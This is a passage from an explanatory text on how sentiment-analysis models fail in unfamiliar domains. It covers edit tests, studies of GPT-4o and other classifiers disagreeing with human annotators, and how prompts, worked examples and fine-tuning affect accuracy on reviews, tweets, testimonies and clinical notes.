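| Delete the sentence about Ines | The plot sentence contributed to the error |
| Change it to "Ines dances at her sister's wedding in chapter two and inherits the farm in chapter nine" | The sad tone of the plot contributed |
| Delete the airport sentence | Any shortening may change the answer, so the plot may not matter |

Deletion also makes the review shorter, so the cheerful version is a useful check. If the model answers correctly when the plot is happy but still fails when the airport sentence is removed, the sadness of the story probably caused this error.

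A similar edit can test whether rare drug names cause the errors on medical text. ChatGPT struggled there mainly with finding the targets, so the example should be an extraction task. For the invented tweet "Day 3 on baricitinib and I can climb the stairs again", the correct answer is "baricitinib, positive". Baricitinib is an arthritis drug that few people outside medicine know, so the researcher replaces the name with "ibuprofen" and asks again.

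If the model now returns "ibuprofen, positive" after missing baricitinib, the unfamiliar name was probably the problem. If it misses both drugs, vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause. The researcher can then keep the tweet the same and change the request from "aspects" to "drugs". If the model then identifies the drug, the original request had not made clear what counted as a target. It is also useful to test a made-up drug name, because a well-known drug's reputation can affect the model's answer.

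A single changed answer proves little, because models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced neutral words in tweets about airlines with other neutral words, and five sentiment systems of the time changed their predictions in 9% to 16% of cases. For such a system, it would be unremarkable if 10% of answers changed after a swap of drug names. The researcher therefore needs many texts and a control edit, such as changing "stairs" to "steps". If rare drug names cause errors, replacing them with common ones should mostly change answers from wrong to right.

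Ribeiro and colleagues turned this kind of test into a method called CheckList, modelled on software testing. A developer lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. Some tests use simple sentences with an obvious answer. Others edit a text in a way that should not change the answer, like the drug swap, or that should move it in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint.

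One CheckList test resembles the problem of book reviews, because the model has to separate the writer's opinion from other people's, as in "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon got 45% to 68% of these sentences wrong. BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews got 39% and 30% wrong, although they scored 92.7% and 94.8% on an ordinary test of film-review sentences. These systems date from 2019 and 2020, and current models probably do much better on sentences this simple.

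A model that labels every book review positive would pass all the plot tests above, because those edits leave the correct answer unchanged. The researcher should therefore also edit the verdict and keep the plot, for example by changing "I finished it in two sittings" to "I gave up after two sittings" and "sharp" to "wooden", which makes the correct answer negative.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built test sets from edits of this kind. A contrast set is a group of texts that differ slightly from one test example but usually need a different answer. A model is consistent only if it gets every version right, including the original. The researchers rewrote 488 film reviews to reverse their verdicts. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the rewritten reviews, and it got both versions right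 in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewritten reviews, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to understand.

Gardner and colleagues advise deciding what each edit is meant to test before seeing any results, because people who sort errors afterwards can easily find categories that suit them. They also wrote their edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the tests would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. The method can only reveal failures, and a model that passes every edit may still fail others.

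### Why GPT-4o and people disagree about film reviews

The largest recent case analysis of this kind is the film-review study by Messerschmidt and colleagues. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences and fragments from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. At least three crowdworkers had scored each text, and the researchers converted the average score to a scale from 0 to 1. They counted texts up to 0.4 as negative, up to 0.6 as neutral and the rest as positive. GPT-4o then labelled 150,030 texts and was told to rely only on the words provided.

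GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on about 71% of the texts, and nearly all the disagreements involved the neutral label. Only 2,735 texts (1.8%) received opposite labels, and in 2,505 of these the annotators chose positive and GPT-4o chose negative. This fits the plot-description explanation, in which dark subject matter makes the model's judgement more negative.

Two researchers read 457 of the opposite judgements and sorted them by cause. They developed the categories while reading and discussed each case until they agreed.

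| Cause of disagreement | Cases | Example | Annotators | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory wording | 72 | "You'll gasp appalled and laugh outraged" | Positive | Negative |
| Outside knowledge about the film or its makers | 67 | "little $1.8 million charmer" | Negative | Positive |
| Appeal only to some viewers | 49 | "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" | Negative | Positive |
| Simile, metaphor or other comparison | 46 | "Like life on an island" | Negative | Positive |
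| Advice to choose something else | 38 | "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" | Negative | Positive |
| Sarcasm or idiom | 30 | "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" | Negative | Positive |
| Fear or distress | 25 | "Ends with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned" | Positive | Negative |
| Remarks about time | 21 | "no rest period, no timeout" | Positive | Negative |
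| Double negation | 6 | "Never seems hopelessly juvenile" | Negative | Positive |
| Other wording | 103 | "That led to their notorious rise to infamy" | Positive | Negative |

Several of these causes would apply to book reviews. A reader may praise a thriller by saying that it frightened them, and in 20 of the 25 cases about distress, the annotators chose a positive label and GPT-4o a negative one. However, the study does not count plot descriptions separately. It includes them in "other", the largest category, along with fragments too short for anyone to judge with confidence.

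The researchers also decided whom they agreed with, and sided with GPT-4o in 203 of the 457 cases (44%). Where GPT-4o had been positive and the annotators negative, they sided with GPT-4o 71% of the time. In the opposite cases they did so only 18% of the time. (The group sizes, 230 and 227, swap places between the paper's text and its tables, so these percentages may be slightly off.)

The figure of 44% applies to the cases the researchers selected, not to GPT-4o's errors in general. They chose the two groups differently. They kept all the cases in which the annotators were negative, including many with scores near the cut-off for neutral. Some of their published examples even have a score of 0.41, which should have counted as neutral. When the annotators were positive, they kept only cases scoring at least 0.8. They were therefore more likely to find doubtful labels in the first group, however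 well GPT-4o performed.

The study provides much stronger evidence than four examples, but it doesn't fully follow the procedure above. It has no comparison set of correct answers, so we can't tell whether sarcasm is more common in the disagreements than elsewhere. The two readers worked towards consensus, so we don't know how well they agreed independently. They read only 457 cases, about 1% of all disagreements, and none of the 15,601 texts that annotators labelled positive and GPT-4o labelled neutral.

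Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o relies on the surface tone of words, while people combine several clues about the writer's situation. Editing the remarks could test this. For example, GPT-4o labelled a remark as positive when the reviewer was advising people to rent another film, "a much funnier film". If replacing "funnier" with "longer" doesn't change the label, the cheerful word was not the cause. The instruction to ignore outside context may also have caused some errors, because people need that context to understand many of the remarks.

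### Three classifiers on Holocaust testimonies

Holocaust survivors' spoken memories differ from product reviews much more than film reviews do. In *From Consensus to Split Decisions*, Jaff (2026) ran three ready-made sentiment classifiers on interviews with 500 survivors, a total of 579,013 sentences. The sentences had no human labels, so the study can measure how much the classifiers agree but not how often they are right.

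| Classifier | Trained on | Negative (%) | Neutral (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPTown | Product reviews in several languages | 45.1 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| CardiffNLP | Tweets | 21.2 | 69.3 | 9.4 |
| SiEBERT | A mixture of sources, with no neutral label | 53.9 | – | 46.1 |

One of the three classifiers labeled most of the sentences emotional, while another labeled most of them neutral. All three agreed on only 21.5% of sentences, and 15.4% received three different labels. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.13.

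The classifiers rarely gave a sentence opposite labels. When NLPTown labelled a sentence negative, CardiffNLP labelled it neutral 63% of the time and positive less than 2% of the time. When Jaff excluded every sentence that either classifier had labelled neutral, kappa rose to 0.74. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a sentence expresses any sentiment. This fits the classifiers' training data, since a product review nearly always contains a judgement, while a survivor may recount events for many sentences without judging them.

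Both kappas need some caution. SiEBERT cannot output "neutral", so it disagrees with any classifier that does, which lowers the 0.13. The 0.74 covers only the 26% of sentences in which both other classifiers detected a clear sentiment, and these are probably the easiest.

Jaff sorted the sentences by how far the three classifiers agreed, so that later researchers can use the unanimous ones or look more closely at the rest. This is an easy way to choose which sentences to read when a domain has no labels. But reading only the sentences the classifiers disagree on would miss errors that all three share. For example, they might all label a description of hunger negative when the speaker is gratefully remembering someone who shared their bread. A sample for reading should therefore include unanimous sentences too.

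As a rough check, Jaff also ran an emotion classifier on samples from each group. It found mostly joy in the unanimously positive sentences. It found anger in 61% to 62% of the unanimously negative samples and in 60% to 67% of the samples on which the sentiment classifiers disagreed, so it did little to explain the disagreements. Human readers would have to judge what those sentences express, and they may disagree too. Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022) found in *A Study on the Ambiguity in Human Annotation of German Oral History* that ambiguity in how people perceive emotion and sentiment limits what such classifiers can currently do for interview archives.

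Larger changes to a text are harder to interpret than minimal edits. In *Sentiment Analysis of Nakba Oral Histories*, Ashqar had ChatGPT analyse Palestinian refugees' testimonies of about 2,500 words and summaries of about 300 words. ChatGPT found more positive and less negative sentiment in the summaries. Ashqar suggests that summarising may emphasise hopeful themes. However, a summary changes the length, wording and selection of events at once, so the comparison cannot show which change affected the results.

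### Is case analysis anecdotal?

Critics often call case analysis anecdotal, because a reader can find an example of almost any cause, and an explanation that sounds right after the fact may be wrong. That criticism is fair for the four cases of 2023. It applies less to a random sample that two people have sorted independently, and least to an edit test, which can show that the reader's explanation is wrong.

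Researchers need to read individual errors because different causes can produce the same score. Suppose two models are each marked correct on 18 of 30 sentences from book reviews, a score of 60%. The first mistakes 12 sad plots for negative opinions, while the second gives 12 sensible answers that are marked wrong because of careless labels. A larger test would measure the 60% more precisely but would not reveal the cause. Reading the sentences shows that the first model needs improvement and the second needs a better test.

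People also find more bugs when they look for them systematically. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who worked without it. A company team that had already tested its sentiment model extensively also found new bugs with it.

Anyone who has ChatGPT's answers from the 2023 test can still read them, and the 30 book sentences would take an afternoon. Researchers can no longer run edit tests, because OpenAI has shut down that version of the model. They can test the plot and rare-word explanations only on other models, whose errors may have different causes.

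## Reducing the errors with prompts, examples and training

The right remedy depends on the cause of the errors. A prompt instruction that only names count as targets may be enough to stop a model from listing side effects and travel bans, but it will not help a model that has never learned that baricitinib is a drug.

| Cause of the errors | Remedy to try first | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
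| The model lists the wrong kind of target | State the target types and rules in the prompt | Borderline cases that the rules do not cover |
| The answers are sensible but break the annotators' conventions | Add worked examples from the domain | A few examples cannot show every convention |
| The model does not know the vocabulary | Train it further on text from the domain | It needs a lot of text, which hospitals rarely share |
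| "Positive" means something else in the domain | Define the labels, then train on labelled texts if that fails | The model may keep to the usual meaning |
| The labels in the test set are wrong | Correct the labels | Changing the model does not help |

An instruction in the prompt that events in the story are not opinions about the book may reduce some of the errors caused by plot description. This is easier to try than deleting the plot sentences, which helped only one of Pang and Lee's two film-review classifiers.

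### Writing the rules into the prompt

Human annotators usually get much more help than ChatGPT had in the 2023 test. Donhauser and colleagues' guidelines for their restaurant sentences explain the difference between explicit and implied mentions, require the sentiment to be about the aspect itself, and limit marking to the first occurrence of a phrase. A model that isn't given the last rule could lose points for marking the same word twice.

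For the COVID-19 tweets, a better prompt might be: "List every person, organisation, drug and vaccine named in the tweet, including those the writer has no opinion about. Copy each name exactly as written."

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested this kind of remedy on medical research abstracts. They asked models to mark names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms, first with a short instruction and then with the guidelines written for the human annotators. An answer counted as correct only if both the exact phrase and its type were right.

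With the guidelines, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on NCBI Disease, a collection of abstracts with marked disease names. On two other collections it rose only from 0.80 to 0.85 and from 0.74 to 0.76. The guidelines probably helped most on NCBI Disease because it has unusual rules, such as a separate label for a disease name that only modifies another noun, as in "breast cancer gene". Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' low scores came mostly from unfamiliar conventions and much less from missing medical knowledge.

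Even with the guidelines, the models scored below a trained system that had reached about 0.92 on the official NCBI Disease test, although that test used different abstracts. Kim and colleagues also had the models compare their answers with the correct ones on ten abstracts and then revise the guidelines, but this added only 0.01 to 0.03. They left small models out of the main experiments because these had followed the revised guidelines unreliably in pilot tests. This unreliability is a problem for hospitals that can only run small models on their own computers.

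Longer instructions are not always better. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) tested prompts for classifying sentences from Japanese American oral histories as positive, negative or neutral. Without worked examples, a concise prompt did best, with an F1 of 82.29%. With examples and retrieved background text added, the most comprehensive prompt scored slightly higher than the concise one, at 82.18% against 80.92%. Models can already recognize positive sentences fairly well, so long instructions add little. They are more useful when they explain labeling rules that the model could not infer.

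### When the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned

The obvious first step for clinical notes is to define "positive" in the prompt, but the model may keep applying the word's usual meaning. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured this problem mainly on toxic language, where definitions also vary. A gaming site may count any disruptive message as toxic, while another collection counts only attacks on protected groups. They first gave nine models only the task's name, then added the official definition, four worked examples, or both. They also tried software that improves prompts automatically.

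The added information corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models had made without it, and the errors that the models had been most confident about were the hardest to correct. A new prompt can also spoil answers that were right before. If e is the original error rate, r the share of errors that the prompt corrects and c the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

new accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − c) + e · r.

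Suppose a model gets 30% of notes wrong and a definition corrects 34.8% of those errors. If the definition also makes 10% of the correct answers wrong, accuracy rises from 70% to only 73.4%. At 15%, the gain disappears. Measuring the benefit therefore requires counting the answers that got worse as well as those that improved.

Casanova and colleagues also found an easy way to spot a conflict before labelling any data. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to the official definition. Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on the same data, with a partial correlation of 0.41. A hospital could ask several models what makes a clinical note positive, and be wary of any whose answer describes the writer's tone instead of the patient's outlook.

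It may be easier to avoid the word "sentiment" and have the prompt ask whether the writer expects the patient to improve or deteriorate, much as Nagoor and colleagues asked their clinicians. The evidence on toxic language suggests that the answers need checking against real labels, because a model may still react to words such as "deterioration" after the question is reworded.

### Adding worked examples

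In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested adding 1, 3, 9 or 27 examples to ChatGPT's prompts. They drew the examples at random from the training data and averaged the scores over three draws. When ChatGPT judged the sentiment towards a given aspect, 27 examples raised its F1 by 7 points on restaurant reviews and 10 on laptop reviews.

They also tested two more elaborate methods on extraction. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example includes the reasoning that leads to the answer. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the user keeps the pairs that recur often.

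| Extraction F1, ChatGPT in 2023 | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 69.14 | 49.11 |
| Three examples | 69.70 | 52.90 |
| Nine examples | 70.37 | 56.43 |
| Nine examples with written reasoning | 64.98 | 50.19 |
| Three examples, 15 answers combined | 73.22 | 55.01 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, for comparison | 77.75 | 66.05 |

Nine examples raised the laptop score by about seven points, but adding reasoning to them removed almost all of the gain. Combining 15 answers helped in both domains but required generating 15 times as many. None of the methods scored as high as BERT.

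The nine examples taught ChatGPT some conventions. It stopped inventing the phrase "computer performance" for a sentence that did not contain it, and it correctly labelled the replaced hard drive as neutral. But when people reviewed the laptop answers and accepted reasonable ones, the score had risen by almost 24 points, and the examples raised it by less than a third as much.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests only on laptops and restaurants, so the results provide little evidence about books or medicine. Examples might help more on the COVID-19 tweets, where the main obstacle was the annotators' choice of targets, than on book reviews, where ChatGPT also misjudged sentiment towards the aspects it was given.

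### Multi-view prompting in 2026

Examples are much more effective with a newer model. In *Prompting Is All You Need*, Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026) tested Google's open 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on reviews of restaurants, hotels, flights and online courses. In one task, the model had to return the aspect phrase, its category and the sentiment, such as "pasta, food quality, positive", and all three had to match the annotation exactly.

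Their method, multi-view prompting, asks for these elements in every possible order. The model might have to name the sentiment first in one request and the category first in another, which gives six orders for three elements and 24 for four. At each step of its answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

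where the sum runs over all possible pieces v, is low when the model strongly favours one of them. Hellwig and colleagues average H over the whole answer, keep the five answers with the lowest averages, and accept a result if it appears in at least three of them. They also restrict the output so that the model can only return phrases that occur in the sentence, which rules out errors such as "computer performance".

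On restaurant reviews from 2015, the method scored 40.88 with no examples, 63.29 with ten and 70.50 with a hundred, so most of the gain came from the first ten. Gemma 4 fine-tuned on about a thousand labelled examples scored 72.41.

The next table shows how this pattern varies between domains. Its results come from self-consistency with five answers, which Hellwig and colleagues ran on the same model for comparison. Multi-view prompting scored one to three points higher on average, but none of the differences between prompting methods were statistically significant.

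| F1 for aspect, category and sentiment | No examples | 10 examples | 100 examples | Fine-tuned Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (2015) | 42.14 | 59.53 | 66.14 | 72.41 |
| Hotels | 36.94 | 62.20 | 66.72 | 71.47 |
| Flights | 40.96 | 59.07 | 68.17 | 73.36 |
| Online courses | 22.36 | 39.43 | 47.20 | 52.94 |

With a hundred examples, the prompted model scored within five or six points of the fine-tuned one in every domain. Scores on course reviews stayed about 20 points below those in the other domains even after fine-tuning, so much of the difficulty comes from the reviews or their labels. A user who saw only the prompted scores might wrongly blame the prompt.

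The output restriction helped most when the model had no examples. On the harder task with four elements, removing it lowered the score on the 2016 restaurant reviews from 39.15 to 29.91. With a hundred examples in the prompt, removing it lowered the score by less than one point, presumably because the examples had already taught the model to copy phrases from the text.

Hellwig and colleagues also tested a model that reasons before answering. Without examples, it scored 44.09 on hotels, compared with 37.07 for multi-view prompting. With a hundred examples, it reached only 56.75, about ten points below self-consistency. This looks like the chain-of-thought result of 2023, but the reasoning model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, not Gemma 4, so the difference may come from the model instead of the reasoning. A fair test would run one model with and without reasoning on the same examples, preferably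 on book reviews and medical posts, which this study did not include.

### Training on many domains or one

With enough labels, a user can train a model instead. On book extraction in the 2023 test, BERT scored 38 after training on restaurant reviews alone, 47 after training on nine other domains and 61 after training on books. Training on more domains can also lower accuracy. On the COVID-19 tweets, it reduced accuracy at judging sentiment toward given aspects from 53% to 39%.

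*Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) reports the largest recent attempt at broad training. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after Snowflake tuned it on its mixture of datasets, alongside two larger models.

| Accuracy (%) | Mixed test set | Laptops | Financial headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 76.65 | 73.22 | 62.88 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.15 | 83.36 | 81.20 |
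| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 83.65 | 83.36 | 84.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the mixture | 93.03 | 86.05 | 91.53 |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by 13 to 29 points and put it ahead of two much larger models from 2024. The lead was only about three points on laptops, where the large models were already good. Part of the nine-point lead on the mixed set probably comes from learning that set's labelling rules, which include "mixed" and "unknown" labels that the prompted models were given only a short description of. Giving those models three examples and chain-of-thought prompts left their results about the same.

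A version of the small model trained to write out its reasoning scored 92.99% on the mixed set, compared with 93.03% for the version without reasoning.

This work provides little evidence about books, which made up only about one in 300 of the training texts, and the researchers report no separate score for them. The test sets also came from the same collections as the training data, so the results do not show how well the model would do in a domain it was not trained on.

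Training data on the same subject can conflict. When the researchers added MAMS, another collection of restaurant reviews, a smaller model did worse on the standard restaurant test, so they left MAMS out of that model's training for the main comparison. Because datasets on similar subjects may be labeled differently, a user should test on the target domain after adding each new source.

Training seems especially useful for teaching models which texts count as neutral. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) trained several models on about 5,100 Turkish shop reviews and compared them with prompted models on the same 1,274 test reviews. BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, got 83.7% right. Among the prompted models that answered every review, the best was Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, which got 77.3%, slightly below logistic regression at 79.6%.

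The gap between BERTurk and Qwen3 came from the neutral reviews. BERTurk recognised 61% of them and Qwen3 only 31%, while the smaller Llama 3.1 labelled 70% of them positive. When Karakaş and Şimşek removed the neutral reviews from the test, the two leading models scored about the same, with BERTurk at 90.4% and Qwen3 at 90.8%. They gave the prompted models no examples, so adding a few neutral reviews to the prompt might have narrowed the gap. Difficulty with neutral text would matter more on the COVID-19 tweets, where most labels are neutral.

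Unfamiliar vocabulary calls for further training on unlabelled text from the domain, which on those tweets helped mainly with judging opinions of drugs.

### Medical models against general ones

Hospitals can choose between a model trained on medical text and a general one. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) compared five models on 20 real notes from a Lisbon hospital. The models had to find 149 diagnoses, symptoms, drugs, doses and other items that an oncology specialist had marked.

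| | F1 | Share of the marked items found | Time for 20 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina, a Portuguese medical model | 0.430 | 65% | 79 seconds |
| Four versions of Llama, prompted | 0.096 to 0.123 | 7% to 9% | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

The 95% intervals for the F1 scores do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 notes. The Llama models missed more than 90% of the items. MediAlbertina found far more, but it also returned twice as many items as the specialist marked. All the models ran on an ordinary laptop without a graphics card, which explains the long running times.

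The comparison does not isolate the effect of medical knowledge. Other researchers had already fine-tuned MediAlbertina to find these kinds of items, while the Llama models had only a prompt with two worked examples. The Llama models were also small, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and compressed to run on a laptop. Larger general models might have done much better.

The benchmark measures entity recognition, which means finding names and phrases and sorting them by type, rather than judging whether a note is hopeful. The result implies that a small prompted model may miss most of the targets in a clinical note, and judging sentiment cannot recover the missed ones. It does not imply that a medical model is better at judging the patient's outlook. GPT-3.5 beat specialised clinical models on the few psychiatric sentences that Valentine and colleagues tested.

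Elvas and Carvalho also review earlier experiments, one of which is a cleaner test of medical training. Researchers fine-tuned MediAlbertina and Albertina, the general Portuguese model it is based on, on the same tasks. Training on 2.6 million medical records raised F1 from 0.811 to 0.848 for finding medical items, and from 0.687 to 0.755 for assertion status, which records whether a note presents a finding as, for example, present or absent. Assertion status is closer to sentiment, because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" name the same symptom, but one is good news and the other is bad. The review gives the medical model's size as both 1.5 billion and 900 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from a larger model.

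Two other experiments in the review suggest that general models can catch up with medical ones, at least at finding names and concepts in text. GPT-4 scored 0.804 at finding clinical concepts in sample medical reports, and 0.861 after researchers added annotation rules, advice on common errors and worked examples to the prompt. BioClinicalBERT, which they had trained on labelled reports, scored 0.901, so the better prompt closed more than half the gap. In the other experiment, a general Llama model fine-tuned on labelled biomedical names scored higher at finding them than the specialised BioBERT.

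### What to do with a new domain

Someone who wants to analyse reviews of medical memoirs, for example, should start by writing down what counts as a target and what each label means. Two people should then label the same 50 or so reviews separately and discuss every disagreement. If they can't agree on what the rules mean, the rules are too unclear for the model to apply reliably.

They should then label perhaps 500 randomly chosen reviews, using 100 as examples and 400 for testing. With 400 test reviews, a measured accuracy of 85% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, and detecting smaller differences takes many more reviews. The test reviews must stay out of the prompts and the training data.

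The user can now compare a few options on the same 400 reviews:

- a prompted model with the written rules;
- the same model with ten and then a hundred examples;
- a smaller model trained on the labelled examples, with logistic regression as a cheap baseline.

A hundred examples may be too few for the trained model. One study in Elvas and Carvalho's review found that extra labels helped less after about 440 sentences, but it tested entity recognition, and sentiment analysis in an unusual domain may need more. If the trained model improves clearly between 50 and 100 examples, labelling more is probably worthwhile.

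Wang and colleagues advised training a specialised model when the output must strictly follow an annotation scheme, when the domain needs expert knowledge or when labels are plentiful. They recommended prompting when labels are scarce or the user needs one system for many domains. This advice is still reasonable, but the 2026 results show that a prompted model with a hundred examples can come close to a trained one.

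Whichever model performs best, people should check its uncertain answers. Hellwig and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a useful signal of uncertainty. When they ran the extra prompts only on the least certain quarter of sentences, scores improved in all but one setting. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

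A model's stated confidence, such as "95% sure", is a poorer guide. When Casanova and colleagues gave models wrong definitions of toxicity, the models' answers changed but their stated confidence did not fall. A model that has misunderstood "positive" can therefore mislabel every note and still report high confidence.

The test reviews show how well a signal finds errors. Suppose a model mislabels 1,500 of 10,000 reviews. People then check the 2,500 that the signal ranks as least certain, correct 90% of the errors they see and introduce no new ones. If those 2,500 reviews contain half of all the errors, accuracy rises from 85% to about 92%. If the signal is no better than random selection, they contain about a quarter of the errors, and accuracy rises to only about 88%.

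Reviews on which the prompted and trained models disagree are also worth checking, since the two may make different mistakes. People should read a random sample of about a hundred answers on which the models confidently agree as well, and repeat this every few months, because the reviews may change and a provider may replace the model.
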